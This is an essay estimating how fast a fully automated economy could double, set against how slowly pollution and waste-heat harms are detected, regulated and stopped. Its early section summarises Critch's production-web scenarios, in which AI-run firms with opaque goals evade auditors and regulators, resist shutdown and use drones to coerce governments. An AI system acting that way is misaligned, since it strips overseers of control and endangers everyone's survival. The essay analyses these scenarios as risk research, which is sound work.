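# Automated industrial growth and the speed of environmental detection and regulation

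## What is being compared and where the worry comes from

In an automated economy, machines do all the work of production, including building more machines. No such economy exists yet, but one would probably grow much faster than today's, because the supply of workers would no longer limit how many factories it could run. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that its physical output could double about once a year, while today's economy takes a few decades to double.

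Factories, mines and power stations also give off heat and pollutants, and they take land and water that people need for other things. Societies usually deal with such harms after they appear. Scientists notice the harm, governments argue and eventually pass a law, and inspectors enforce it. For harms that affect the whole planet, this tends to take years or decades. The worry is that an automated economy could do fatal damage sooner. Judging this worry requires comparing how fast such an economy grows with how fast people notice harm and stop it.

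### Steady doubling

The doubling time of a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate is the time it takes to double. If the quantity starts at size P and its doubling time is T years, it reaches P × 2^(t/T) after t years.

A pollutant's danger level here means the amount at which the Earth stops being habitable for humans. If a pollutant now at 1% of that level doubles every year, it passes the danger level in about six years and eight months. If it doubles every 25 years, it takes about 166 years. After three years of annual doubling, a little over three and a half years remain, but the pollutant is still at only 8% of its danger level, and most people who saw that figure would think they had plenty of time.

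Real growth is less tidy. Cleaner technology can cut the pollution from each factory, and shortages can slow the building of new ones.

### From measurement to wind-down

On the human side, people have to do six things, roughly in this order, before a harmful kind of growth actually stops:

1. Measure the thing that is changing. For a new harm, there may be no instrument in place that records the right quantity.
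2. Recognise that the readings are abnormal and lie outside the natural variation of weather, seas or living things.
3. Find the cause, well enough that the companies responsible cannot easily blame something else.
4. Decide what to do, which for a planetary harm usually means that many governments have to agree.
5. Enforce the decision against companies that would rather carry on.
6. Wind down the harmful activity. Construction crews have to abandon half-built plants, and people who depend on the output need another supply.

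Growth continues through the first five steps and part of the sixth. Some steps can overlap. For example, a government may start drafting a law while scientists still disagree about the cause. But a society that waits for evidence of harm before it acts cannot skip any step.

Controlling a machine requires knowing when to stop it as well as being able to. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, made this point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because the body sends back no information about its position. The owner of a fast machine may likewise have an off switch but not know in time that he should use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before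 he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's factory stays the same size, so a six-month delay in stopping it leaves its owner with six months' worth of unwanted bottles. In an industry that keeps doubling, each month of delay does more damage than the month before.

### From swarms to companies

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas considered a more exotic case, microscopic robots that turn plants and animals into copies of themselves and give off waste heat. He calculated that a swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection in the climate, would need about 20 months to consume the living world. A faster swarm would give off more heat, so monitors would notice it sooner.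 Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every scenario he examined.

This is encouraging, but mostly about the first steps in the chain. Nobody would defend a swarm that was eating the forests, so once monitors had found it, the decision to destroy it would be easy, even if the job itself was hard. It would be harder to decide to restrict an industry that supplies cheap houses and food, because it has the support of customers, shareholders and governments.

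In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) moved the worry from swarms to companies. He imagined a firm that buys steel and sells mining robots, and another that buys mining robots and sells steel. The two could trade forever without a human customer. Alexander also gave a good reason to doubt that such loops would form. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to companies that sell to people, and so on, so nobody has a motive to pay for a closed loop. It would have to arise by accident, perhaps through a long series of suppliers that each departed slightly from what their customers wanted. He called the exercise speculative and wrote that he did not expect the future to look like this.

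### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave competition as the missing motive. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several versions of one story, which he called the production web.

The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly their whole job, and companies that hold back fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading mainly with one another. Manufacturers grow alongside them, using robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Together these firms need nothing from outside the group. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the firms' workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages, and goods become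 very cheap.

Then the human safeguards fail. Banks run by people are too slow for the firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the records they would have used to track the firms' activity. Courts can't help much, because American antitrust law judges companies by their effect on consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that the firms are working against human survival, the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines don't, gradually run out.

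Critch also wrote a version in which banks and regulators adapt, but it ends the same way. Some banks automate themselves and keep up with the transactions. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the firms spend, how the spending serves their business objectives, and how those objectives benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments cannot carry one out without civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

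This version is the most useful for comparing speeds because better measurement does not save anyone in it. The failure comes later, at the decision and the wind-down. Critch calls the underlying pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out the individual steps. In another variant, the software replaces engineers before managers, and the outcome is the same.

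The fastest version is the "flash economy". It starts with decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are programs that make deals and hold money without a human manager. There are dozens of them by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Within six months, work begins on automated mines and factories. In the second half of the year, one DAO starts building free houses, eventually 100,000 a day. Some officials are alarmed, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs appear to be doing good.

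In the second year of Critch's story, three DAOs begin covering the Earth's surface with factories that build factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more every day until its resources run out and it shuts down. If none shut down, their number would multiply by six each day, doubling about every nine hours, and a single factory would become some 60 million in ten days. Critch has these events unfold over months, so shortages must be holding the factories back, and he took no position on how fast such a story could really go. A nine-hour doubling time is very fast even by the standards of people who expect explosive growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, treats days or weeks as the limit for robot doublings.

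### What the stories assume

Two years later, Critch retold the production web with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI. This version added damage to the climate and two endings. In the better one, people manage a coordinated shutdown and then face decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, possibly with famine. In the worse one, they fight the automated companies or die before they can organise a defence.

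All versions of the scenario depend on competition being quick and thorough. One reviewer, who admired Critch's post and assigned it to every student he mentored, found this unconvincing because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. The objection has some force, since construction and utilities tend to change slowly and the production web cannot become self-sufficient without them.

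Critch also assumes that the firms' real objectives are opaque. They are encoded in large networks of parameters, which developers tuned for productive business practice without making human survival part of the goal. Because shareholders also need oxygen, software that fully served them would presumably take that into account, so the story depends on a gap between what the owners want and what the software pursues.

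Another worry is that people get cheap goods at once and lose their land and water gradually, until they depend for survival on the firms that are harming them. Critch and Russell point to oil and tobacco companies, which people built and which then interfered with regulation for years. Critch asked his readers not to focus too much on how fast the technology arrives, because he thinks the same process could happen slowly. If he is right, a long doubling time would give people more chances to act but would not guarantee that they acted.

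People have sometimes caught up with fast machines. Critch and Russell cite the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many firms wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, and people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. Farmland and aquifers, however, cannot recover in an afternoon as share prices can.

The stories illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. They contain no measured growth rate for any pollutant and no estimate of how much the Earth could take. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) separately estimated a 50% chance that humanity dies out through a gradual automation of industry, in addition to a 35% chance that it dies out after losing control of an early general-purpose AI system. He expected most of the industrial risk to become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040, with the last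 people dying between 2040 and 2050. The 50% figure is a personal judgement that combines pollution and resource depletion with armed conflict. It also rests partly on a guess that between 1 and 10% of people would knowingly tolerate the replacement of humanity.

One reader commenting on that essay doubted that tolerance of this sort would decide the matter. The reader argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who strongly oppose extinction, so opposition would be less scarce than agreement that extinction was coming and on which policies would prevent it. That seems right, and it suggests that the outcome depends mainly on recognising the harm and deciding what to do about it.

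### Habitability, and harm that nobody intends

The Earth counts as habitable here as long as large populations can live on its surface, with breathable air, drinkable water, land that grows food and tolerable temperatures. If people can survive only in sealed shelters, it is no longer habitable. This definition makes it hard to show that industry would make the Earth uninhabitable, because a world with submerged coasts and frequent famines would still be habitable, even though regulation would have failed dreadfully.

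The comparison concerns habitability lost as a side effect of production. Critch and Russell classify risks by who is responsible and whether anyone intends harm. They place the production web among risks with no single responsible group, separate from the use of AI as a weapon by criminals or states. This distinction matters because heat and pollution rise with the amount of industry, so they can be measured, and readings may become abnormal some time before they reach dangerous levels. An attacker can hide the preparations, choose the moment, and kill with far less industry than it would take to overheat a planet. Critch's stories include both kinds of harm (in the flash economy, armed drones are used to pressure heads of state to cooperate), but the comparison covers only the loss of land, water, air and a tolerable climate.

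Another reader in the same discussion argued that technology able to run a whole economy without people would also make it possible to kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident, long before pollution did so. Critch agreed that this was the more likely route to extinction within a decade. His industrial forecast covered slower cases, running to 2050, in which people keep control of the early systems but later lose control of the economy.

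Testing the side-effect case requires estimating how fast an automated economy doubles, how much growth would make the Earth uninhabitable, how long Earth observation takes to notice something new, how many doublings remain after detection, and how long laws and enforcement take. Adding the delays from detection, lawmaking and enforcement at different growth rates gives a first answer, which can be checked against the records of Bitcoin mining and AI data centers. The remaining questions are how the answer changes if AI systems run the monitoring and enforcement, and whether caps set in advance would work better than rules written after the harm appears.

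## Estimating how fast an automated economy could double

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they make. An automated economy could reinvest much more, so its growth would depend mainly on how quickly machines could make more machines.

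Government statistics contain most of the data needed for the calculation. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers electricity, ore and machining. As Binder recounts, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points.

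### A two-sector example

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and robots that cost nothing do all the work. Building a machine takes ten tonnes of steel. A machine in the steelworks makes ten tonnes of steel a year, and a machine in the machine shop builds one new machine a year. One machine in ten wears out each year.

The example economy starts with 200 machines, half in the steelworks and half in the shop. The steelworks makes 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, just enough for the shop to build 100 machines. Twenty of those replace worn-out machines and 80 add to the stock, so the stock grows at 40% a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is then the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate, or about 1.7 years (21 months).

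The same answer comes from two equations. Let s be the tonnes of steel made each year, m the machines made each year and g the growth rate. The shop uses all the steel, so s = 10m. New machines must cover both growth and wear, so m = (g + 0.1)(s/10 + m). Substituting 10m for s gives m = (g + 0.1) × 2m, so g = 0.4.

The economy grows more slowly if its machines are poorly divided between the steelworks and the shop. With 150 machines in the steelworks and 50 in the shop, the shop builds only 50 machines a year, of which 20 are replacements, so the stock grows at 15% a year and two-thirds of the steel goes unused. Longer working hours speed up growth. If the original 200 machines ran twice as long each week and wore out no faster, they would build 200 machines a year instead of 100, and growth would rise from 40% to 90%.

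### The calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an automated economy could double, using data on 398 American industries. The 2017 input-output tables show the materials and services that each industry uses up. Other government accounts show the stock of equipment and buildings and how fast it wears out. This stock is worth about $34 trillion, including roads, waterworks and public power stations. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%.

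With many industries, the two equations become one equation about lists and tables of numbers:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, table A gives the goods it uses up, D gives the replacements for its worn-out capital, and K gives the capital it needs. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g at which all industries can grow at the same time. The solution also gives the mix of industries that achieves this rate.

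Operating hours matter as much here as in the small example, so Binder repeats the calculation for several working patterns. Under "emergency utilization", plants run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. At the theoretical maximum, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He expects an automated economy to fall between the two. He then adds costs one at a time.

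| Costs included so far | Growth rate per year, emergency utilization | Doubling time | Growth rate per year, round the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months (1.2 years) | 0.95 | 9 months |
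| Ordinary consumption | 0.32 | 26 months (2.2 years) | 0.57 | 15 months |

The United States does not seem to be a special case. Binder uses coarser tables for 18 rich countries, leaving out Britain and Ireland because of faulty data, and gets an average doubling time of 1.3 years with free labour. Germany is slowest at 1.8 years, and France takes about one year.

### Robots, mines, delays and consumption

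Binder prices a mass-produced humanoid robot at $30,000 and estimates that, working day and night, it does the work of about four people. For mental work, he uses an estimate that 10^15 calculations a second would match a human brain, though the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At that rate, one $425,000 server, with its share of the building and power supply, replaces about 130 workers.

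These costs barely slow the economy. But if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency utilization drops from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises by about 70%, to 18 months. Binder understates this in an August article, writing that a tenfold increase has no significant effect on growth.

Mining gets harder as people use up the best deposits. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment means mining roughly as much again as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the size of today's, mining a tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much equipment. The ore would also be close to 0.1% copper. Below about that grade, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it takes at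 least a hundred times as much energy. Builders could replace copper with aluminium in most wiring. He finds that poorer ores take only about 0.02 off the growth rate, because metal mining is such a small industry.

Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy by today's methods would largely exhaust the world's oil, and the climate limits how much coal could replace it. In the table, Binder accounts for both poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining and drilling need. That allowance looks too small. When he models full electrification directly, at costs projected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, even before accounting for delays and consumption. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* objected that four hours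 of storage is far too little for a reliable solar supply, and Binder agreed. His August article puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. That is probably the better estimate for an economy that uses present technology without using up the world's coal.

Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory ties up materials without producing anything. If each machine in the two-sector example took six months to enter service, growth would fall from 40% to about 32.5%, and the doubling time would rise from 21 months to about 26. In the American calculation, Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years,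 and permits and local opposition can add more. Even if the average delay for structures were two years, the economy would double in about a year and a half, before accounting for mining costs and consumption.

The last row of the table assumes that people consume some of the output. Binder uses a standard economic model in which the growth rate equals the return on investment minus people's impatience, all divided by a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Economists usually put that number between 1 and 2. A simpler calculation assumes that the economy reinvests half its output, which gives a doubling time of 20 months. Nobody knows how much people would save. An arms race would increase saving, while attractive new consumer goods or a fear that the world was about to end would reduce it.

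### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that mostly makes goods used to produce other goods. Today's economy is more like the lopsided example with 150 machines in the steelworks. In the fastest-growing mix, construction would rise from about 5% of American output to about 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (Binder, 2026) models the changeover with a planner who divides investment among 71 industries without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. The planner's ultimate production goals matter little. A result called the turnpike theorem shows that, over a long enough period, the best plan is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired goods at the end, much as a driver on a long trip detours to use a motorway.

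In this model, machinery and metals double within months. Utilities, mainly electricity, take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs energy. If the economy saves half its output and new plant takes six months to enter service, utilities first double in 4.3 years and then in another 2.3. With 30% saved, the first doubling takes 5.3 years and the second 3.2. Converting old factories and buildings saves a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

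Both sets of figures assume that full automation is available from the first day and that investors respond at once, so a real changeover could start more slowly. It could also start faster if the economy has already shifted towards machinery and data centers by the time full automation arrives.

A boom could also start in a small part of the economy. Binder considers an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of national income each year. If that share is 13% of GDP, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If it is 0.1%, doubling takes about twelve years, so cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays it by only about seven years. In the slower case, the new sector would make up less than 5% of the economy for about the first six years, and a regulator watching national totals would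 see very little change from it.

### Better methods and learning curves

The estimate so far assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, with robots in place of people. Those methods suit an economy where labour is expensive. A mining company without workers doesn't need offices, driver's cabs or a payroll department. It also doesn't make sense to build a machine that lasts 30 years if the economy doubles every year, because the economy will be about a billion times larger by the time the machine wears out. Cheap equipment that lasts a few years would allow faster growth.

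Older methods can also work better than new ones when labour costs almost nothing. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern mill but needed less machinery per tonne of steel. Recalculating with such changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months before consumption. He uses only methods that industry has used at some point, but some of the gains depend on guesses about how flimsy equipment can be before it stops working, and he did not recalculate the effects of scarcer resources.

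In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a similar starting speed by rougher methods. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital, so it could replace that capital on its own in about two years. They think the gains from running factories day and night would outweigh the cost of the robots, and that highly capable AI management could make factories two to four times as productive. This brings the doubling time to a year or less.

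Davidson and Hadshar's other method starts with a single robot, which would cost about $100,000 and do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot population doubling that fast would need new factories within weeks, and rushed construction is expensive, so they raise the estimate to one or two years. They then lower it because AI engineering would be cheap. Neither method is precise, and they give "about a year" in one place and "a few years" in another.

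Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up after that because of learning curves. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time production doubles. If robots and other machinery become half as costly to make, the same output can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Across the whole economy, costs have halved about once every three doublings of production. The cost of computer chips has halved with every fifth of a doubling, while some energy industries need as many as ten doublings. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar guess that it will take one to five.

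Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of output, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years, output has grown 512-fold and now doubles in six and a half weeks. If the pattern continued forever, output would become infinite at the end of year six, so something has to interrupt it.

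Davidson and Hadshar use animal reproduction to guess the shortest doubling time an automated economy could reach. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so machines complex enough to rebuild an economy might eventually double as quickly. The pair also extrapolate the learning curves up to 10^14 robots, the number that could run on 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth. The middle case gives a doubling time of a few hours. The fastest gives less than a second, which is absurd and shows how unreliable the method is when extrapolated that far.

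A more basic problem is that lower costs do not necessarily mean faster self-reproduction. Binder finds that the von Neumann growth rate of the United States has more than halved since 1947, even though engineers learned a great deal in that time. They mostly saved labour by adding machinery. Engineers with free labour would try to save machinery instead. They might succeed, but the historical curves do not show how quickly they would do so.

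Land and minerals could also hold growth back. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an automated economy by how many machines one machine can build in a year. If better technology raises that number, growth accelerates, and the stock of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. But if production also needs a natural resource in fixed supply, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. In their model of this case, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of income that goes to the resource's owners.

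That share is now below 5%. With a 5% share and technology improving by 1% a year, an automated economy would eventually grow by 20% a year, doubling about every three and a half years. (The same improvement gives about 1.5% growth today.) Growth could be much faster at first, while machines were still scarce. Trammell and Korinek doubt that limited resources will stop growth in the foreseeable future, because human energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

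Forecasters also disagree about diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, and weigh nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that they and other forecasters rely on the AK model, in which output stays proportional to capital at any scale. The two-sector example has the same property. The essay also predicts that AI will accelerate growth, but by orders of magnitude less. Binder's input-output data support proportional returns for the first few doublings, since mines and power stations would need somewhat more capital but could still expand. The data provide much weaker support for proportional returns at a hundred times today's output.

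### How fast the energy supply could double

Advanced technology might allow much faster growth than any of the methods in the 2017 tables. For energy, at least, we can estimate the limit from the energy payback time, which is how long an energy source takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if energy were the only constraint, the number of panels could grow no faster than 10% a day, so it would take about seven days to double.

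Real solar power falls far short of this. Using the 2017 tables, Binder finds a payback time of about 1.6 years for an economy run on present-day solar panels, so such an economy could not double in less than about 13 months. Much of the energy used to make a panel goes into the sturdy materials that let it survive outdoors for 25 years. A fast-growing economy could do without most of that material.

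He therefore designs a system to last one year. The panels are thin plastic films, like the sheets farmers spread over fields, and steel staples hold them to the ground. Each film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust back into iron, supply power at night. The whole system, including batteries and a 1,000 km transmission line, generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days.

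The payback time leaves out two things that slow growth. Building the factories that make the panels takes energy, and in a fast-growing economy most of these factories are too new to have spread that energy over much output. Materials also spend time in furnaces, on trains and in queues. With both included, Binder's designs could double the energy supply in roughly ten days to a month, even with up to twelve days of transport and waiting at each link of the supply chain.

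Some parts of the design are unproven. Perovskite panels of this type are not yet in large-scale production, and the battery catalyst needs to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Building 100 terawatts of these systems would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

This result covers only the energy sector. It shows that energy need not prevent doubling within weeks, but not whether robots, vehicles and computer chips could be produced fast enough. These have long supply chains and are much harder to analyse from first principles. With existing technology, no consumption and no construction delays, Binder's improved economy doubles in about seven months. It would still take five and a half months if energy were completely free, so the other sectors account for most of the doubling time.

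### Reasons for slower growth

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, examines how quickly today's factories could supply the robots an automated economy would need. It found that production has been doubling about every three years on average across five types of robot. Humanoid production doubles every six months, but only about 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. Industrial arms are a more mature product, and their production takes about eight years to double.

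The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong motion of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Current production of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went into them. New factories take six to nine months to build in China when cost is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere.

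To see how much urgency can speed up production, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime output of tanks, aircraft, synthetic rubber, drones and shells. In the most comparable cases, the factor by which output grew each year became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. If a sudden leap in robot abilities caused similar demand at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

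This is good evidence of a slow start, but it is little help in estimating later growth, because Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build robots. Reducers also don't look like a lasting obstacle, since making them doesn't require clean rooms, as chipmaking does, and output could rise 10 to 30 times under strong demand.

Advanced computer chips might be a harder bottleneck to overcome. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* argued that production of the best chips might be too complex to double every year, regardless of spending. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. He admitted that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry.

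A broader objection is that some work may resist automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks that all have to be done. Even if machines become a thousand times better at most of them, output still depends on the "weak links", the few tasks that people do. In their model, fitted to the past 70 years of American automation, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060.

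In Jones and Tonetti's long-run results, growth becomes explosive if machines eventually do every task, but if people always have to do a few, it slows to the rate at which they get better at those tasks. The two paths look almost the same for the first 75 years. They call their numbers very preliminary, and they estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. The historical pace of automation would also be a poor guide if AI learned most of the remaining tasks within a few years, as Binder's calculation assumes.

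Binder answers the weak-link objection by arguing that people freed from other work could do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needs a human, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. This assumes that office workers can retrain as, say, repair technicians and move to where the machines are. Growing 20-fold takes more than four doublings, so an industrial boom could become very large even if the tasks that need humans eventually limit it.

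Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 5* (2026) examines which tasks those might be, using the occupations that a self-reproducing economy needs, mostly in heavy industry. More than half of the work is either unnecessary without human staff or can be done remotely, and a third requires moving about and using one's hands. Half of that manual work takes place in factories and about a third outdoors. The remaining 18% is maintenance and repair, which is particularly hard to automate because breakdowns are unpredictable and often happen in cramped places. If humans did only the maintenance and repair, they would do about 6% of all the work, close to Binder's one task in 20.

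The roboticist Rodney Brooks sees a more basic difficulty. Human dexterity depends on touch, with some 17,000 receptors in the hand, and most robot developers do not try to reproduce it. Binder answers that most jobs do not need such good hands. People with simple hook prostheses farm and weld, and in a factory a machine can hold the tool directly. This is convincing for routine factory work, but less so for repairs or for fitting the floppy bundles of cable inside vehicles, a job no machine can yet do from start to finish. Binder thinks robots could manage most construction, but he did not check this task by task.

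Demand could also run out. One reader of Part 1 asked who would buy all these goods, which is close to Scott Alexander's doubt about companies that trade only with each other. Consumers could absorb the first few doublings, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Growth beyond that would need another motive, and the usual suggestion is military rivalry.

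None of these calculations gives the probability that an automated economy will grow this fast. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it to an online forum commented that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This is right, and Binder partly concedes it. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be correct. Governments may also decide to restrict it, although he expects competition between them to make this hard.

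The main estimates are below. Some describe the whole economy and others a single industry, so they are not rival answers to one question.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot production today | about 3 years | Average recent trend for five types of robot; people run the factories | Denain and Rivière |
| Production of established robot types after a surge in demand | 10–16 months | Growth speeds up as in past wars; robots do not build robots | Denain and Rivière |
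| Output in a partly automated economy | about 14 years once growth reaches 5% a year | Automation follows its historical pattern; human tasks hold back the rest | Jones and Tonetti |
| Electricity and other utilities, starting from today's economy | 4.3 years, then 2.3 years | Full automation from the start; half of output saved; six-month construction delay | Binder |
| Automated economy, emergency utilization | 1.2 years | 2017 methods; construction delays; everything reinvested | Binder |
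| Automated economy, round-the-clock running | 9 months | The same, with no stoppages | Binder |
| Automated economy with ordinary saving | 2.2 years | Emergency utilization; people consume part of the output | Binder |
| Automated economy without fossil fuels | nearer 2 years than 1 | Solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's production costs | Binder |
| Automated economy with better-chosen methods | 4–8 months | Only methods already used somewhere; everything reinvested | Binder |
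| Robots, at first | about 1 year | Present physical technology; abundant AI to direct it | Forethought |
| Robots, eventually | days or weeks | Costs keep falling; machines reproduce as fast as small animals | Forethought |
| Energy supply alone | 10 days to a month | One-year solar systems; some technology not yet proven at scale | Binder |

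## Estimating how much growth would make the Earth uninhabitable

The number of doublings before an industrial pressure reaches its danger level is the base-2 logarithm of the danger level divided by today's amount. Rough figures are good enough, because if the danger level is wrong by a factor of two, the answer changes by one doubling, which is one year in an economy that doubles annually.

Environmental pressure can grow more slowly than output if machines become more efficient. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), two-thirds of the world's energy supply escapes as heat before doing useful work. Avoiding all of that loss would triple the work done per unit of energy, which would allow output to double about one and a half times without using more energy, but an economy can make this saving only once.

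### Waste heat

All the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. The Energy Institute puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules). Dividing this by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives 19 terawatts, or 0.037 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. These figures are usually rounded to 20 terawatts and 0.04 watts per square metre.

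Carbon dioxide has a much larger warming effect than waste heat. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that the carbon dioxide people have added to the air has a warming effect of 2.37 watts per square metre. Its concentration has risen from about 277 parts per million before industrialization to 425.6. The effect grows with the logarithm of the concentration, so a doubling would give 2.37 × ln 2 / ln(425.6/277), or about 3.8 watts per square metre. To match that, waste heat would have to grow about a hundredfold, or 6.7 doublings. This would take about 270 years if energy supply kept growing at its 2025 rate of 1.7% a year.

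These are global averages, but industry is not evenly spread. Waste heat already warms large cities noticeably, so areas near dense clusters of factories could become too hot long before the planet as a whole does.

### How much warming people can survive

People cool themselves by sweating, which works only if the sweat can evaporate. Wet-bulb temperature is the lowest temperature to which evaporating water can cool the air. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, took six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C as the limit of survival. They calculated that some regions would begin to exceed this limit at about 7°C of global warming. At 11–12°C of warming, the regions exceeding it would include the places where most people now live.

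Later work suggests that lethal heat would arrive with less warming. More detailed climate models, reviewed in *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, produce such conditions around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia at only 3–4°C of warming. The 35°C limit also came from theory. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* recounts that when physiologists tested volunteers in gradually increasing heat, they found no single wet-bulb temperature at which the volunteers' bodies could no longer cope. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that the European heatwave of 2003 killed people at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C.

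Warming of 12°C is a reasonable danger level for habitability, the point where large populations would have nowhere left to live outdoors. The threshold may be higher, since northern Canada and Siberia might remain tolerable, but billions of people would have to move there and grow food in poor soils while the surrounding ecosystems failed.

### Balbi and Lingam's model

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, asked how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use before it overheated its planet. Their model balances the heat a planet receives against the heat it radiates, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and has an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C). If waste heat adds Q watts per square metre, the warming is

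ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

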